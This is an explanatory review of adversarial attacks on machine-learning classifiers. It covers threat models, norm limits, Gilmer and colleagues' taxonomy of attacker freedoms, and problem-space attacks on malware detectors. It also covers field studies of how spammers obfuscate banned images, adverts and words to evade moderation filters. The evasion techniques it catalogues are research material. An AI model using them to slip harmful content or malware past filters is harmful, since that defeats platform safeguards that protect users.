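# How deployment context shapes the adversarial perturbations a classifier faces

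## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what is a deployment context?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input intended to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", label a photograph "permitted" or "prohibited", or match a face to a name in a staff register. The deployment context is the classifier's task, input channel, users, observers, attackers and surrounding system. What an attacker changes, and how much, depends largely on this context.

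Research on adversarial perturbations began with spam email. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, recount how Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and later Lowd and Meek, altered spam messages until simple statistical filters let them through. About ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". They found that image-recognition networks changed their output after alterations too small for a person to notice, which researchers are still trying to explain. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a panda picture that a network labels correctly and a second picture that looks identical to a person but gets a different label.

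In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to terminology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call such an attack evasion. Evasion happens after training, when the classifier is in use. Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, has different defences.

### The norm-bounded problem

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour image). It computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The label is the class with the highest probability.

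A loss function measures how wrong the output is. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the loss is small on examples with known labels. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and alters the input so that the loss becomes large:

choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and δ (delta) is the list of amounts the attacker adds, one for each number in x. L is the loss. The bars stand for a norm, which gives the size of δ as a single number, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size. A perturbation within the limit is norm-bounded. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this set-up in well over fifty papers. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election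 Systems*, still start from it when they attack classifiers that read marks on ballots.

Most of this work uses one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed.

Suppose a simple classifier receives the four-pixel image x = (0.3, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3), where each number is a pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier computes the score x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ and assigns label A if the score is above zero and label B otherwise. Here the score is 0.3 − 1.4 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it assigns A, which we assume is correct. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this score into a probability of 60% for A. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.51.

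The attacker wants the score below zero. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full 0.1, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, which lowers the score by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 0.7. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker does best to make larger changes to the pixels with larger weights. Under an ℓ0 limit of one pixel, the attacker turns the third pixel black.

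| Limit on δ | Resulting image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ0 size | Score | Probability of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (0.30, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 0.1 | (0.20, 0.80, 0.50, 0.40) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 | −0.30 | 43% | 0.85 |
| ℓ2 ≤ 0.2 | (0.25, 0.80, 0.45, 0.35) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 4 | −0.37 | 41% | 0.90 |
| ℓ0 ≤ 1 | (0.30, 0.70, 0.00, 0.30) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | −1.40 | 20% | 1.62 |

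All three perturbations change the label to B, but they would look different on a full-size picture. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits tend to produce a faint texture across the whole image, while the ℓ0 limit tends to produce a few conspicuous dots.

A real network has no weights to read off like this, but an attacker who knows its parameters can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. The early fast gradient sign method moves every pixel once by ε in the direction the gradient indicates. Later methods take many small steps and bring the result back within the limit after each one. They find good perturbations but are not guaranteed to find the best one.

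*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives the typical ℓ∞ limits, ε, as 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Researchers chose such limits as a rough approximation of what a person would not notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change in any of these norms, because nearly every pixel takes on its neighbour's value.

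*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the norm limit as a threat model, not a full theory of what looks similar to people. A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the version above, the attacker wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack; a targeted one aims at a particular wrong label), knows the model well enough to compute gradients, and can add any δ up to size ε. Whether a given system faces such an attacker is a separate question, as Serban and colleagues stress, and answering it requires knowing the application.

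The threat model also determines what a robustness figure means. Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in a tested set. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly after cropping and 80 correctly after blurring. If it mislabels no photograph in both cases, its worst-case accuracy over cropping and blurring is 60%.

### Inputs with no original

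The formula requires a starting input x, and many attackers have none. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example of image spam, an advert that a spammer drew from scratch to get past statistical filters. It has no clean version, so there is no δ to measure.

For this reason they count any input designed to make a classifier err as an adversarial example, whether it was altered from an original or built from scratch. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. Carlini and Wagner use the term only for near-copies of a real input, so they exclude hidden voice commands, which are sounds that a phone transcribes as an instruction but people do not hear as speech. The narrow definition suits mathematical analysis, but the broad one is more useful to anyone who runs a filter, because an advert that gets through does the same harm however the spammer made it.

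Many alterations of a real original also change it by much more than any small ε. One example is obfuscation, which hides content from a classifier but may be obvious to people, such as putting a heavy mosaic over part of a picture or replacing letters in a banned word with digits.

### Accidental corruption and distribution shift

Classifiers also fail when nobody is attacking them. Corruption is accidental damage to an input from fog, a dirty lens, a failing sensor or file compression. Researchers imitate it with standard filters. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) describes a widely used set of 15, including frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

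Corruption occurs regardless of the classifier's weak points, and the four-pixel image illustrates how much this matters. If noise randomly moves each pixel up or down by 0.1, only 3 of the 16 equally likely patterns bring the score below zero. An attacker with the same limit picks one of those 3 every time. For a weighted sum like this one, with weights of similar size, the attacker's effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. At 10,000 pixels, the attacker's effect is about 100 times larger.

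Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a classifier was trained on and those it receives in use. It is a property of the whole stream of inputs, so each individual input may be flawless. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the example of Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images mostly show water birds against one kind of background and land birds against another. A classifier that relies on the background does badly when the backgrounds are switched, even though those images have not been adversarially perturbed. Shift commonly appears when a classifier moves to a new environment, meaning a new set of conditions under which inputs arise, such as another site, camera, platform or period.

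The categories overlap in some cases. A foggy winter corrupts each image and also shifts the stream of inputs, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) classifies changes in weather and lighting as shift. A wave of attacks also shifts the stream. Purpose distinguishes an adversarial perturbation from the other categories, but it often can't be determined from the pixels. For example, a blurred logo is a corruption if the camera shook, but the same blur is an adversarial perturbation if a fraudster added it.

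Still, some alterations are more common in one class than in another, so their presence is evidence of the class. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence as how many times more often an alteration occurs in one class than in the other. If 6 in 100 prohibited pictures had a mosaic and 2 in 100 permitted ones did, the ratio would be 3.

### The five parts of a deployment context

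Five parts of the context affect the form a perturbation takes: the payload, the observers, the attacker's access, the input channel and the surrounding system. Suppose a man uploads a private photograph of a former partner to a social platform that bans such pictures and runs a classifier on every upload. He then prints the photograph and holds it up to a camera at her office, where a face-recognition system opens the gate for staff.

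The payload is what must survive the alteration for the attack to be worthwhile. On the platform, people who see the picture must still recognise the woman. As long as they do, the man can crop the picture, tint it or put a thick border round it, a case Gilmer and colleagues discuss. He needs any label except "prohibited". At the gate he needs one particular label, her name, so the print must still match the stored record of her face, and a tint that helped on the platform may spoil that match. He may well change nothing. The print would still be an adversarial example, because the system would be wrong to accept a piece of paper as a person. People do attempt such attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks or deepfakes and some with pictures or videos of other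 people.

Observers are the people who also see the classifier's input. The platform's users have no original to compare the picture with, so a visible border does the man little harm until one of them reports the post. A guard at the gate would notice a man holding up a photograph, however faint the changes to its pixels. That constraint applies only when a guard is present.

An attacker has white-box access if he knows the model's internals, and black-box access if he sees at most its outputs. The man has only limited black-box access in both places. On the platform, he sees only whether the post stays up, and the platform might ban his account after a single attempt. At the gate, he sees only whether it opens, and he has to make a trip for every try. He could partly get around these limits by practising on a model of his own, because perturbations that fool one model often fool another.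 In other settings, the rules make the internals available. Kamal and colleagues assume white-box access to ballot readers because US voting-equipment standards forbid manufacturers to keep their specifications proprietary.

The input channel is how the input reaches the classifier. An upload delivers a file, so the pixel values the man chose arrive more or less intact unless the platform resizes or compresses them. With a print held up to a camera, the ink, lighting, distance, viewing angle and lens also affect the pixel values, and this can change which perturbations work best. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples of ballot marks. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations worked best as files, but on paper the best were ℓ2 or ℓ1 (which limits the sum of all the changes), depending on the model.

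The last part is the surrounding system, which is everything besides the classifier that helps decide the outcome. On the platform this includes user reports, moderators and account bans, which may make even a weak classifier good enough to deploy. At the gate it may include more sensors. Gilmer and colleagues note that the iPhone's face unlock uses a depth map and a heat map as well as an ordinary picture. A flat print has the wrong depth however the man alters its pixels. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes method in response, would have a mask made instead of using a photograph.

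## What does each deployment allow an attacker to change?

What an attacker can submit to a classifier varies a great deal from one deployment to the next. Gilmer and colleagues sort the possibilities into five kinds:

- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from those the classifier normally meets. He may change it only in ways that a person could not detect, even by comparing it with the original.
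- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker again has to work with the input he receives, but he may change it as visibly as he likes if the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input. The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain kind of content, such as any picture of any cat. This includes cases where people see nothing and the payload is a function, as with malware that has to run.
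- Unconstrained input. The attacker may submit anything at all.

The attacker must start from a given original only when making indistinguishable or content-preserving perturbations. In the other cases, they can start from any input they choose or create one from scratch.

Being free to choose the input helps an attacker a lot. An attacker limited to one input has to find a change that works on it, while an attacker who can choose any input can look for one that the classifier already gets wrong and submit it unaltered. Gilmer and colleagues found people doing this for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. These people presumably had no special expertise in machine learning, and they fooled the app with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, among other things.

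A starting point also matters only if somebody can compare the result with it. For example, a man in a prosthetic mask started, in a sense, with his own face, but a guard who has never seen him without the mask can't judge how much it changes his appearance.

### Accomplices, bystanders and guards

The category also depends on who sees the input and what they want. People watching a pirated boxing match are accomplices who want the stream to stay up, so they tolerate odd cropping, a wide border or a picture re-filmed from a television screen. Users who come across the private photograph on the social platform are bystanders who neither help the man nor look for alterations. A guard looks for trouble, so any input a guard sees has to pass as genuine.

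The table applies this to six scenarios from Gilmer and colleagues, who sketch them without claiming to know every relevant fact about the systems. The gate in the table stops people whose faces are on a banned list and lets everyone else in, which is the opposite of how the office gate described earlier works.

| Deployment | Starting point | What must survive | Who is watching | Resulting form |
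|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated sports stream | The live match, which the pirate can't swap for another | A match that viewers can enjoy | Viewers, as accomplices | Content-preserving perturbation, often large and obvious |
| Email spam | None; the spammer writes what he likes | An advert that the recipient can read | The recipient, as a bystander | Content-constrained input |
| Malware | Any program, new or altered | The harmful function | Often nobody | Content-constrained input |
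| Face-recognition gate | Any member of the banned group, in any disguise | A face that looks real and mostly uncovered | Guards who don't know the banned faces | Non-suspicious input |
| Voice assistant | Any sound, recorded or composed | A command that the device obeys | Someone in the room, in effect a guard | Non-suspicious input |
| Stolen phone with face unlock | None | A match with the owner's face | Nobody | Unconstrained input |

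Small changes to a deployment move it to a different category. If the gate has no guards, an attacker can wear anything that gets past the camera. If the gate admits people on a list, as the office gate does, the attacker has to resemble a particular person on it. Other researchers designed glasses for this purpose, but Gilmer and colleagues think an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise because it could also fool the guard. In spam, a sender who has to deliver one particular message has less freedom than one who just wants to get any advert through.

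An attacker targeting a voice assistant has to make the audio sound innocent only in the rather special case where someone is within earshot and the device does not answer aloud. A spoken confirmation of a purchase, for example, would reveal the attack however innocent the original sound was. An attacker who doesn't mind the reply probably doesn't mind an odd noise either, and then the attack is unconstrained.

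Even with a listener present, it is hard to say which commands are non-suspicious. Researchers have built some that people hear as a burst of unintelligible noise and others that are 99% similar to an ordinary recording. Gilmer and colleagues remark that which of these a listener would find less suspicious depends on where the device is.

Later work adds automated observers. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht et al., 2019), a taxonomy written with driving systems in mind, includes perturbations that must evade detection software placed around the classifier. It also considers people who see only the output. An attacker might remove the pedestrians from a car's map of the scene and leave everything else in place, so that it still looks like a plausible street. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025) treats automatic detection and human inspection as separate tests, and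 adds a third for whether an adversarial image still works after compression. The human inspection test uses people's judgments of how altered an image looks instead of a norm.

### Does any deployment require an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which the attacker would have to make an indistinguishable perturbation, but found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, which makes an attack easier to deny and may keep a method working for longer. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start with a different input.

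The examples that other papers give of attackers who need inconspicuous changes tend to fail. A driver who wants to defeat traffic cameras has a reason to keep his licence plate looking normal, since police who pull him over for something else might notice an altered one. However, if the altered plate makes the camera read someone else's number, that person can challenge the ticket, and a human reviewer will then read the plate correctly. Simulated mud or a spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the reviewer too. Similarly, a bank teller can catch an altered cheque by comparing the image with the transaction. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it.

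Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, came to the same view after examining deployed systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. They found that most of the relevant attackers could not make small changes to a model's inputs, and that nothing would limit attackers to small changes anyway. Their evidence comes from one team studying its own organisation's systems, but it is first-hand, which is rare in this debate. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that errors from visible changes matter just as much and may well be more common.

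Researchers usually defend the study of small perturbations for reasons that have little to do with attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against a real adversary as one of three common motives. The other two are finding out how badly a model can do in the worst case and measuring progress towards human-level abilities, since a change that makes no difference to a person should make none to the model. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of a cat picture that a classifier labels as guacamole. No one is going to use that picture in an attack, but the error is still evidence of something basic about how these models behave.

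The norm limit also makes classifiers easier to test. Testing a classifier on a new input requires knowing the right label. If the new input lies close enough to one that already has a label, researchers can assume the label carries over, and a computer can then score the classifier on any number of perturbed inputs without human help. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the researchers who proposed this test meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would generalise.

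Gilmer and colleagues accept all of this as basic research, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, defends it in a footnote. They object to papers that work on the toy problem and then claim to make deployed systems more secure. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a forum post, makes the same distinction and says that people outside the field often miss it.

Several candidates for a real deployment have appeared since. *AdVersarial* (2018) concerns ad blockers that recognise adverts by how they look on the page. Its attacks misled seven ad detectors every time, by perturbing adverts, "this is an ad" logos and ordinary content. In one attack, a user posts a perturbed picture on Facebook that makes the blocker remove somebody else's content. Carlini (2021) also lists ad blockers, content filters and malware detectors among the real systems that researchers should attack.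 Ad blocking involves real money, and a publisher has good reason not to spoil the look of a page. But a visitor never sees the unaltered advert, so the altered one could look slightly odd and still serve the publisher's purpose.

A camera distorts a scene in ways that have no usable gradient, and earlier attacks on physical objects often compensated with large, strange patterns. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) replaces the missing gradient with an approximation. The researchers report that changes within a small ℓ∞ limit then reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, and they believe they are the first to achieve this in the physical world. An attacker who wanted to change an object invisibly might now be able to, although the result gives attackers no new reason to need an invisible change.

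*Hide and Seek* (2022) reports a user study in which participants played auditors inspecting suspicious images. Some saw each adversarial image beside its original, some could consult other clean images from the same dataset, and some had no images for comparison. The study equates stealth with an invisible change only in the side-by-side condition.

A deployment would therefore require indistinguishability only if an observer who is not on the attacker's side has the original and checks the input against it. The attacker must also be unable to pick another input. Even these conditions may not be enough for digital files, because the observer could use a computer to compare the two files and find any change. The remaining cases are physical objects and files that were legitimately recompressed in transit.

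*SoK* (2024) instead redefines indistinguishability so that it applies to all five kinds that Gilmer and colleagues list. Its definition uses a hypothetical judge, with the abilities of a person or of any real system that people have built, who has to tell adversarial inputs from legitimate ones. For a voice assistant, the judge would compare the attacker's sound with the sounds normally heard in a home, without reference to an original input. Applying the definition requires a model of human perception, and *SoK* acknowledges that no well-established mathematical framework exists for one.

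### Changes that correspond to no real object

An attacker who uploads a picture can add δ directly to the numbers that the classifier receives, but an attacker with a piece of malware usually can't. A malware detector typically receives a feature vector, which is a list of numbers that another program has computed from the app, such as a 1 if the app can send text messages and a 0 if it can't.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes the feature space, which is the set of all possible feature vectors, from the problem space, which is the set of real objects, such as apps. A function φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). An attacker who has worked out which features he wants must work backwards to an object that has them. For software there is no clear way to do this, and many feature vectors correspond to no working program.

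Suppose a detector scores each app by adding 2 points if it can send texts, adding 1.5 if it has permission to read the phone's location, subtracting 3 if it looks up the location and subtracting 1 if it has a settings screen. It labels the app malicious if the total is above zero. Malware that makes money by texting premium numbers, and has none of the other features, scores 2.

| Change to the features | Score | Label | Can the attacker make it? |
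|---|---|---|---|
| Remove text sending | 0 | Harmless | No, the malware would stop earning money |
| Set text sending and location lookup to 0.5 each | −0.5 | Harmless | No, an app has each feature or lacks it |
| Add the location lookup | −1 | Harmless | No, the lookup needs the permission |
| Add the lookup and the permission | 0.5 | Malicious | Yes |
| Add the lookup, the permission and a settings screen | −0.5 | Harmless | Yes |

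The attacker did not want the location permission, which counts against him, but he had to add it to make the lookup work. The paper calls such by-products side-effect features and writes them as η (eta). If T is the series of edits that the attacker makes to the object, the features he ends up with are

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change he was aiming for. Side-effect features do not follow the gradient, so they may help him or hurt him, and with software he generally can't calculate them in advance. He has to search. He can mutate the program at random and learn from the results, or he can use the gradient as a rough guide to which edits to try.

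An attacker's edits must meet four constraints. The attacker must be able to make them. The edited object must behave as before on a chosen set of tests. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The edits must also survive any automatic clean-up before classification, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs. An earlier attack on a PDF malware detector showed that the detector relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects, a feature that is easy for an attacker to abuse and for a defender to strip out.

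The paper then proves two theorems about when an attack exists. An attack on the real object can succeed only if an attack in feature space also succeeds within the limits that the four constraints place on the features. An operator can therefore be reassured if a complete search of the permitted changes finds no attack. An attack found within those limits may still be impossible to build, as the location lookup illustrates, but it can be built if the attacker knows edits that can produce any permitted change to the features. Someone who can set every pixel of an uploaded image independently comes close to having such edits.

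A limit on the size of δ has little meaning in this setting. Gilmer and colleagues criticise two papers on malware defence that limited the number of features an attacker could change, because malware authors have no reason to keep to such a limit. One useful edit to a program may change many features at once.

Attacks remain practical despite these constraints. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* presents an attack on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that adds up weights much like the example above. The attack cuts pieces of working code out of harmless apps, along with the statements each piece needs to run, and inserts them into malware. It only adds code, so that the malicious part keeps working. In experiments using a dataset of about 150,000 apps, it evaded both DREBIN and a version that other researchers had hardened against such attacks, and producing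 one adversarial app took a few minutes on average. The paper assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector.

A web publisher edits a page's code, but a visual ad blocker classifies the image that the browser renders from that code. The publisher can use a pixel pattern that fools the blocker only if some code produces it and the page still works.

### The access that research attacks assume

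An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from what he can submit, and researchers often assume that this knowledge is perfect. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked such assumptions against practice by asking 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach in their systems. They recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities between April and July 2023. About half had models in production, and most worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America.

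Only 4.1% of cases let an outsider both see the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. Without the requirement to see the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. A quarter of the participants gave outsiders no access to the training data, inputs, model or outputs. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker would have to develop the attack on another model.

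Grosse and colleagues also asked survey respondents how many queries (inputs) an outsider could submit, and compared the answers with the number needed by the black-box attacks in eleven papers.

| Queries open to an outsider | Share of participants | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
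| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, since most of the attacks need a number of queries in a range that few companies allow. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs a few hundred queries also works on any system that allows more, so it would be feasible on somewhere between 24% and 29% of the participants' systems. However, a company that allows unlimited queries can easily impose a limit later, and Grosse and colleagues advise researchers to aim for attacks that need fewer than 100.

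Even attackers with full knowledge of a system may fail at first. Evtimov and colleagues seldom succeeded on the first attempt when they attacked their own organisation's systems, although they knew every software component and all of the model's parameters.

The survey also offers indirect evidence of how common problem-space constraints are. Over half of the participants worked with inputs that had between 10 and 1,000 features, far fewer than the pixel values in an ordinary photograph, and 37.8% relied on a subject-matter expert. Grosse and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need similar expertise to know which changes to the features make sense.

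These figures describe what practitioners believe about their own systems, and attackers may have access that the practitioners don't know about. Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the 4.1% they report for white-box access. They also did not break the answers down by application, so a company that runs a spam filter can't use the figures to estimate how much access spammers usually have.

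## What do people do to banned images and text to get them past platform filters?

The people whom researchers have observed posting banned images and text on social platforms mostly make changes that anyone can see.

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) report what they call the first systematic study of pornographic adverts altered to get past filters. Between March and August 2018 they collected 4,042,698 images from the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo, which both ban explicit pictures. They found 4,353 altered pornographic adverts, about one in 930 images. Most promoted pornographic videos, websites or apps, and some promoted gambling, drugs or items for video games.

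### Altered adverts on two Chinese platforms

These adverts must keep their contact details readable and enough of their sexual content visible to attract customers. Yuan and colleagues used both constraints to build a detection tool, Malèna. It first discards every image that has neither text nor a QR code. It then finds the people in each remaining image, traces their outlines and classifies each person separately, so that noise elsewhere in the picture affects the result less. Finally, it runs the image through four existing detectors: commercial services from Google, Baidu and Clarifai, and an open-source model from Yahoo. Malèna flags an image as an altered advert if its own network finds explicit content and at least one of the four detectors does not.

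The researchers sorted the alterations into seven types and suggested why each one works.

| Technique | Adverts | Share | Likely effect on a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, such as random specks | 2,130 | 48.9% | Adds fine detail that obscures the edges of objects |
| Occlusion, such as a sticker over part of the body | 1,517 | 34.8% | Hides the most telling region |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% | Presents shapes at angles missing from the training data |
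| Blur | 829 | 19.0% | Softens edges |
| Colour change | 160 | 3.7% | Removes skin colour as a clue |
| Texture, such as a brick pattern over the picture | 132 | 3.0% | Obscures edges, as noise does |
| Transparency, usually with a second image overlaid | 46 | 1.1% | Lowers contrast and so weakens edges |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some adverts combine techniques. The study counts 816 adverts (18.7%) with at least three techniques. A few of the paper's percentages do not match its counts. It gives 19.8% for these 816 adverts and 1.0% for transparency.

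Of the adverts, 35.6% got past all four detectors. Yahoo's model caught the most (39.7%), followed by Baidu's (35.5%), Google's (30.1%, printed as 30.9%) and Clarifai's (28.5%).

To measure the techniques' individual effects, the researchers applied five of them, at four settings each, to 250 unaltered pornographic pictures and ran Google's and Yahoo's detectors on the results. All five could reduce detection substantially. A little noise reduced it about as much as a lot, while stronger blur and transparency reduced it more. The effect of rotation depended on the angle, perhaps because the training data contained pictures rotated at only some angles. Both detectors performed best with a tint close to skin colour, which suggests that they relied partly on colour.

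The spammers worked in bulk, and 91% of their adverts shared explicit content with at least one other advert. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of a single picture, made with different combinations of noise, blur, occlusion and other transformations. One advert on Tieba appeared 4,171 times, posted by 251 users. With so many copies, a spammer can tolerate losing most of them, so no single copy has to be a very good adversarial example.

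They also disguised the contact details, which a platform could otherwise read automatically. Some adverts used handwritten or semi-transparent lettering, and more than 200 replaced sensitive words, such as the name of a messaging app, with slang or with characters that sound or look similar. Of the 1,430 QR codes in the adverts, 595 could not be read by ZBar, an open-source scanner, but still worked in WeChat, the app that customers were likely to use. The codes only had to work in the customer's app, which was better at reading damaged codes than the scanner a filter might use. One advert showed different content on white and black backgrounds, so what a viewer saw depended on the browser.

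### The search for near-invisible changes

Yuan and colleagues also looked for the kind of perturbation that most researchers study. They searched the adverts for clean-looking images that got past all four detectors and found none, even after widening the search to images without contact details.

To check whether Malèna would have missed near-invisible adversarial examples, the researchers made 200 with Carlini and Wagner's method, aiming them at Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model classified all 200 as harmless, but Malèna caught 196. The researchers conclude that spammers probably applied a fixed set of edits and did not compute perturbations from a model's gradient.

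The test supports that conclusion for attacks on ordinary detectors. It does not cover perturbations aimed at Malèna itself. The researchers accept that these would be possible, but spammers in 2018 had no reason to attack a tool that nobody had deployed.

### Which adverts the sample misses

The sample includes only images with contact details, so it leaves out anyone who shared banned pictures without selling something. It also under-represents adverts with well-hidden text. In a test on 250 known adverts, Malèna missed 38, in 26 cases because it failed to detect the text.

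The sample excludes adverts that all four detectors caught, which makes the detectors look worse than they were. If there were 4,000 such adverts, including them would lower the share missed by all four from 35.6% to about 19%. The sample also lacks images that the platforms blocked at upload or removed before the researchers' program reached them. The shares in the table therefore describe successful alterations, and an edit that spammers tried often but that nearly always failed would hardly appear.

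The sample may also include images that nobody altered. The seven counts in the table add up to 5,897, and the 816 adverts with three or more techniques account for at least 2,448. This leaves at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 adverts, so at least 88 used none of the seven techniques. A detector may have missed some of these through ordinary error.

False alarms are another possible source of error. In the researchers' test, 91% of the images Malèna flagged were altered adverts, but half of all the test images were altered adverts. Where only one image in 930 is an altered advert, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged images unless a person removed them. Yuan and colleagues describe the 4,353 adverts as "confirmed" in one place and as automatically detected in others.

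The results may not transfer to other countries either. A smaller check of 80,000 images from popular tweets turned up six altered adverts, or about one in 13,000. The researchers attribute the difference to China's stricter ban on explicit content. Platforms there remove such pictures regularly, which gives spammers a reason to disguise them.

The detectors they tested date from 2018. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues have since built a test for classifiers around obfuscations of this kind (*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, 2023). *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested current commercial moderation services in about 600,000 queries, using simple transformations chosen without reference to any particular model. It concludes that these transformations still break modern moderation, but this laboratory result doesn't show which ones people now use.

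### Illicit adverts on Twitter

In a larger field study, *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) searched the platform for illicit adverts of every kind between November 2022 and April 2023. They began with known hashtags, used a text classifier to pick out the adverts among the results, and took new hashtags and accounts from those adverts for the next search. They scanned over 53 million tweets and found 12.4 million adverts. About 70% were for pornography and sexual services, 13% for gambling and 8% for illegal drugs.

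The total is consistent with the six adverts in 80,000 images. The earlier check counted only altered pornographic pictures in popular tweets, whereas this study counted any illicit advert, altered or not, in places where such adverts were likely to appear. Because the search was targeted, the proportion of adverts among the scanned tweets is not a reliable estimate for Twitter as a whole.

Some advertisers altered the text by using slang or mixing characters from several languages. Others kept the text harmless and put the advert elsewhere, such as in the username, an attached picture or the options in a poll. One post offering forged certificates had an innocuous English sentence as its text and advertised the service in its pictures and Chinese username. A filter that checks only the text would correctly classify that text as harmless and miss the advert.

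Over 90% of the adverts were still online two months after publication, but Twitter had banned almost 80% within six months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evasion tactics may explain the early survival. Slow moderation would produce the same pattern, so we can't judge how well the tactics work from the survival figures alone. The cause may not matter much to the advertiser, since two months is a long time to find customers.

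People also turn banned text into pictures. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* describes users who post screenshots of abusive messages, usually with visual interference added, so that a text filter has no text to check. Its 2023 pilot study examined 5,000 toxic items from Twitter, Instagram, Weibo and Tieba and derived 21 rules for transforming such text, which the researchers used to generate test images for moderation software.

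### Misspellings that people write

Changing the spelling of a banned word is simpler than putting the word in an image. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected over 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online. They drew on 18.3 million texts from nine datasets, including tweets, search queries, and comments on Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. They chose sources rich in offensive language because people who write it have a reason to disguise it.

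The ANTHRO method relies on the observation that altered words tend to sound like the originals. It gives every word a code based on its sound, using an extended version of an old system for indexing surnames in which "Smith" and "Smyth" share a code. The extension treats look-alike characters as the letters they replace, so a zero counts as an "o". To find variants of a word, ANTHRO looks up words with the same code and keeps those within a set number of single-character edits. With a limit of two edits, "dirrrty" counts as a variant of "dirty" because it has two extra letters.

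The method cannot distinguish deliberate alterations from typos, and most of the spellings it collected are variants of inoffensive words. The 600,000 figure therefore measures how much people's spelling varies rather than how many times they tried to evade filters.

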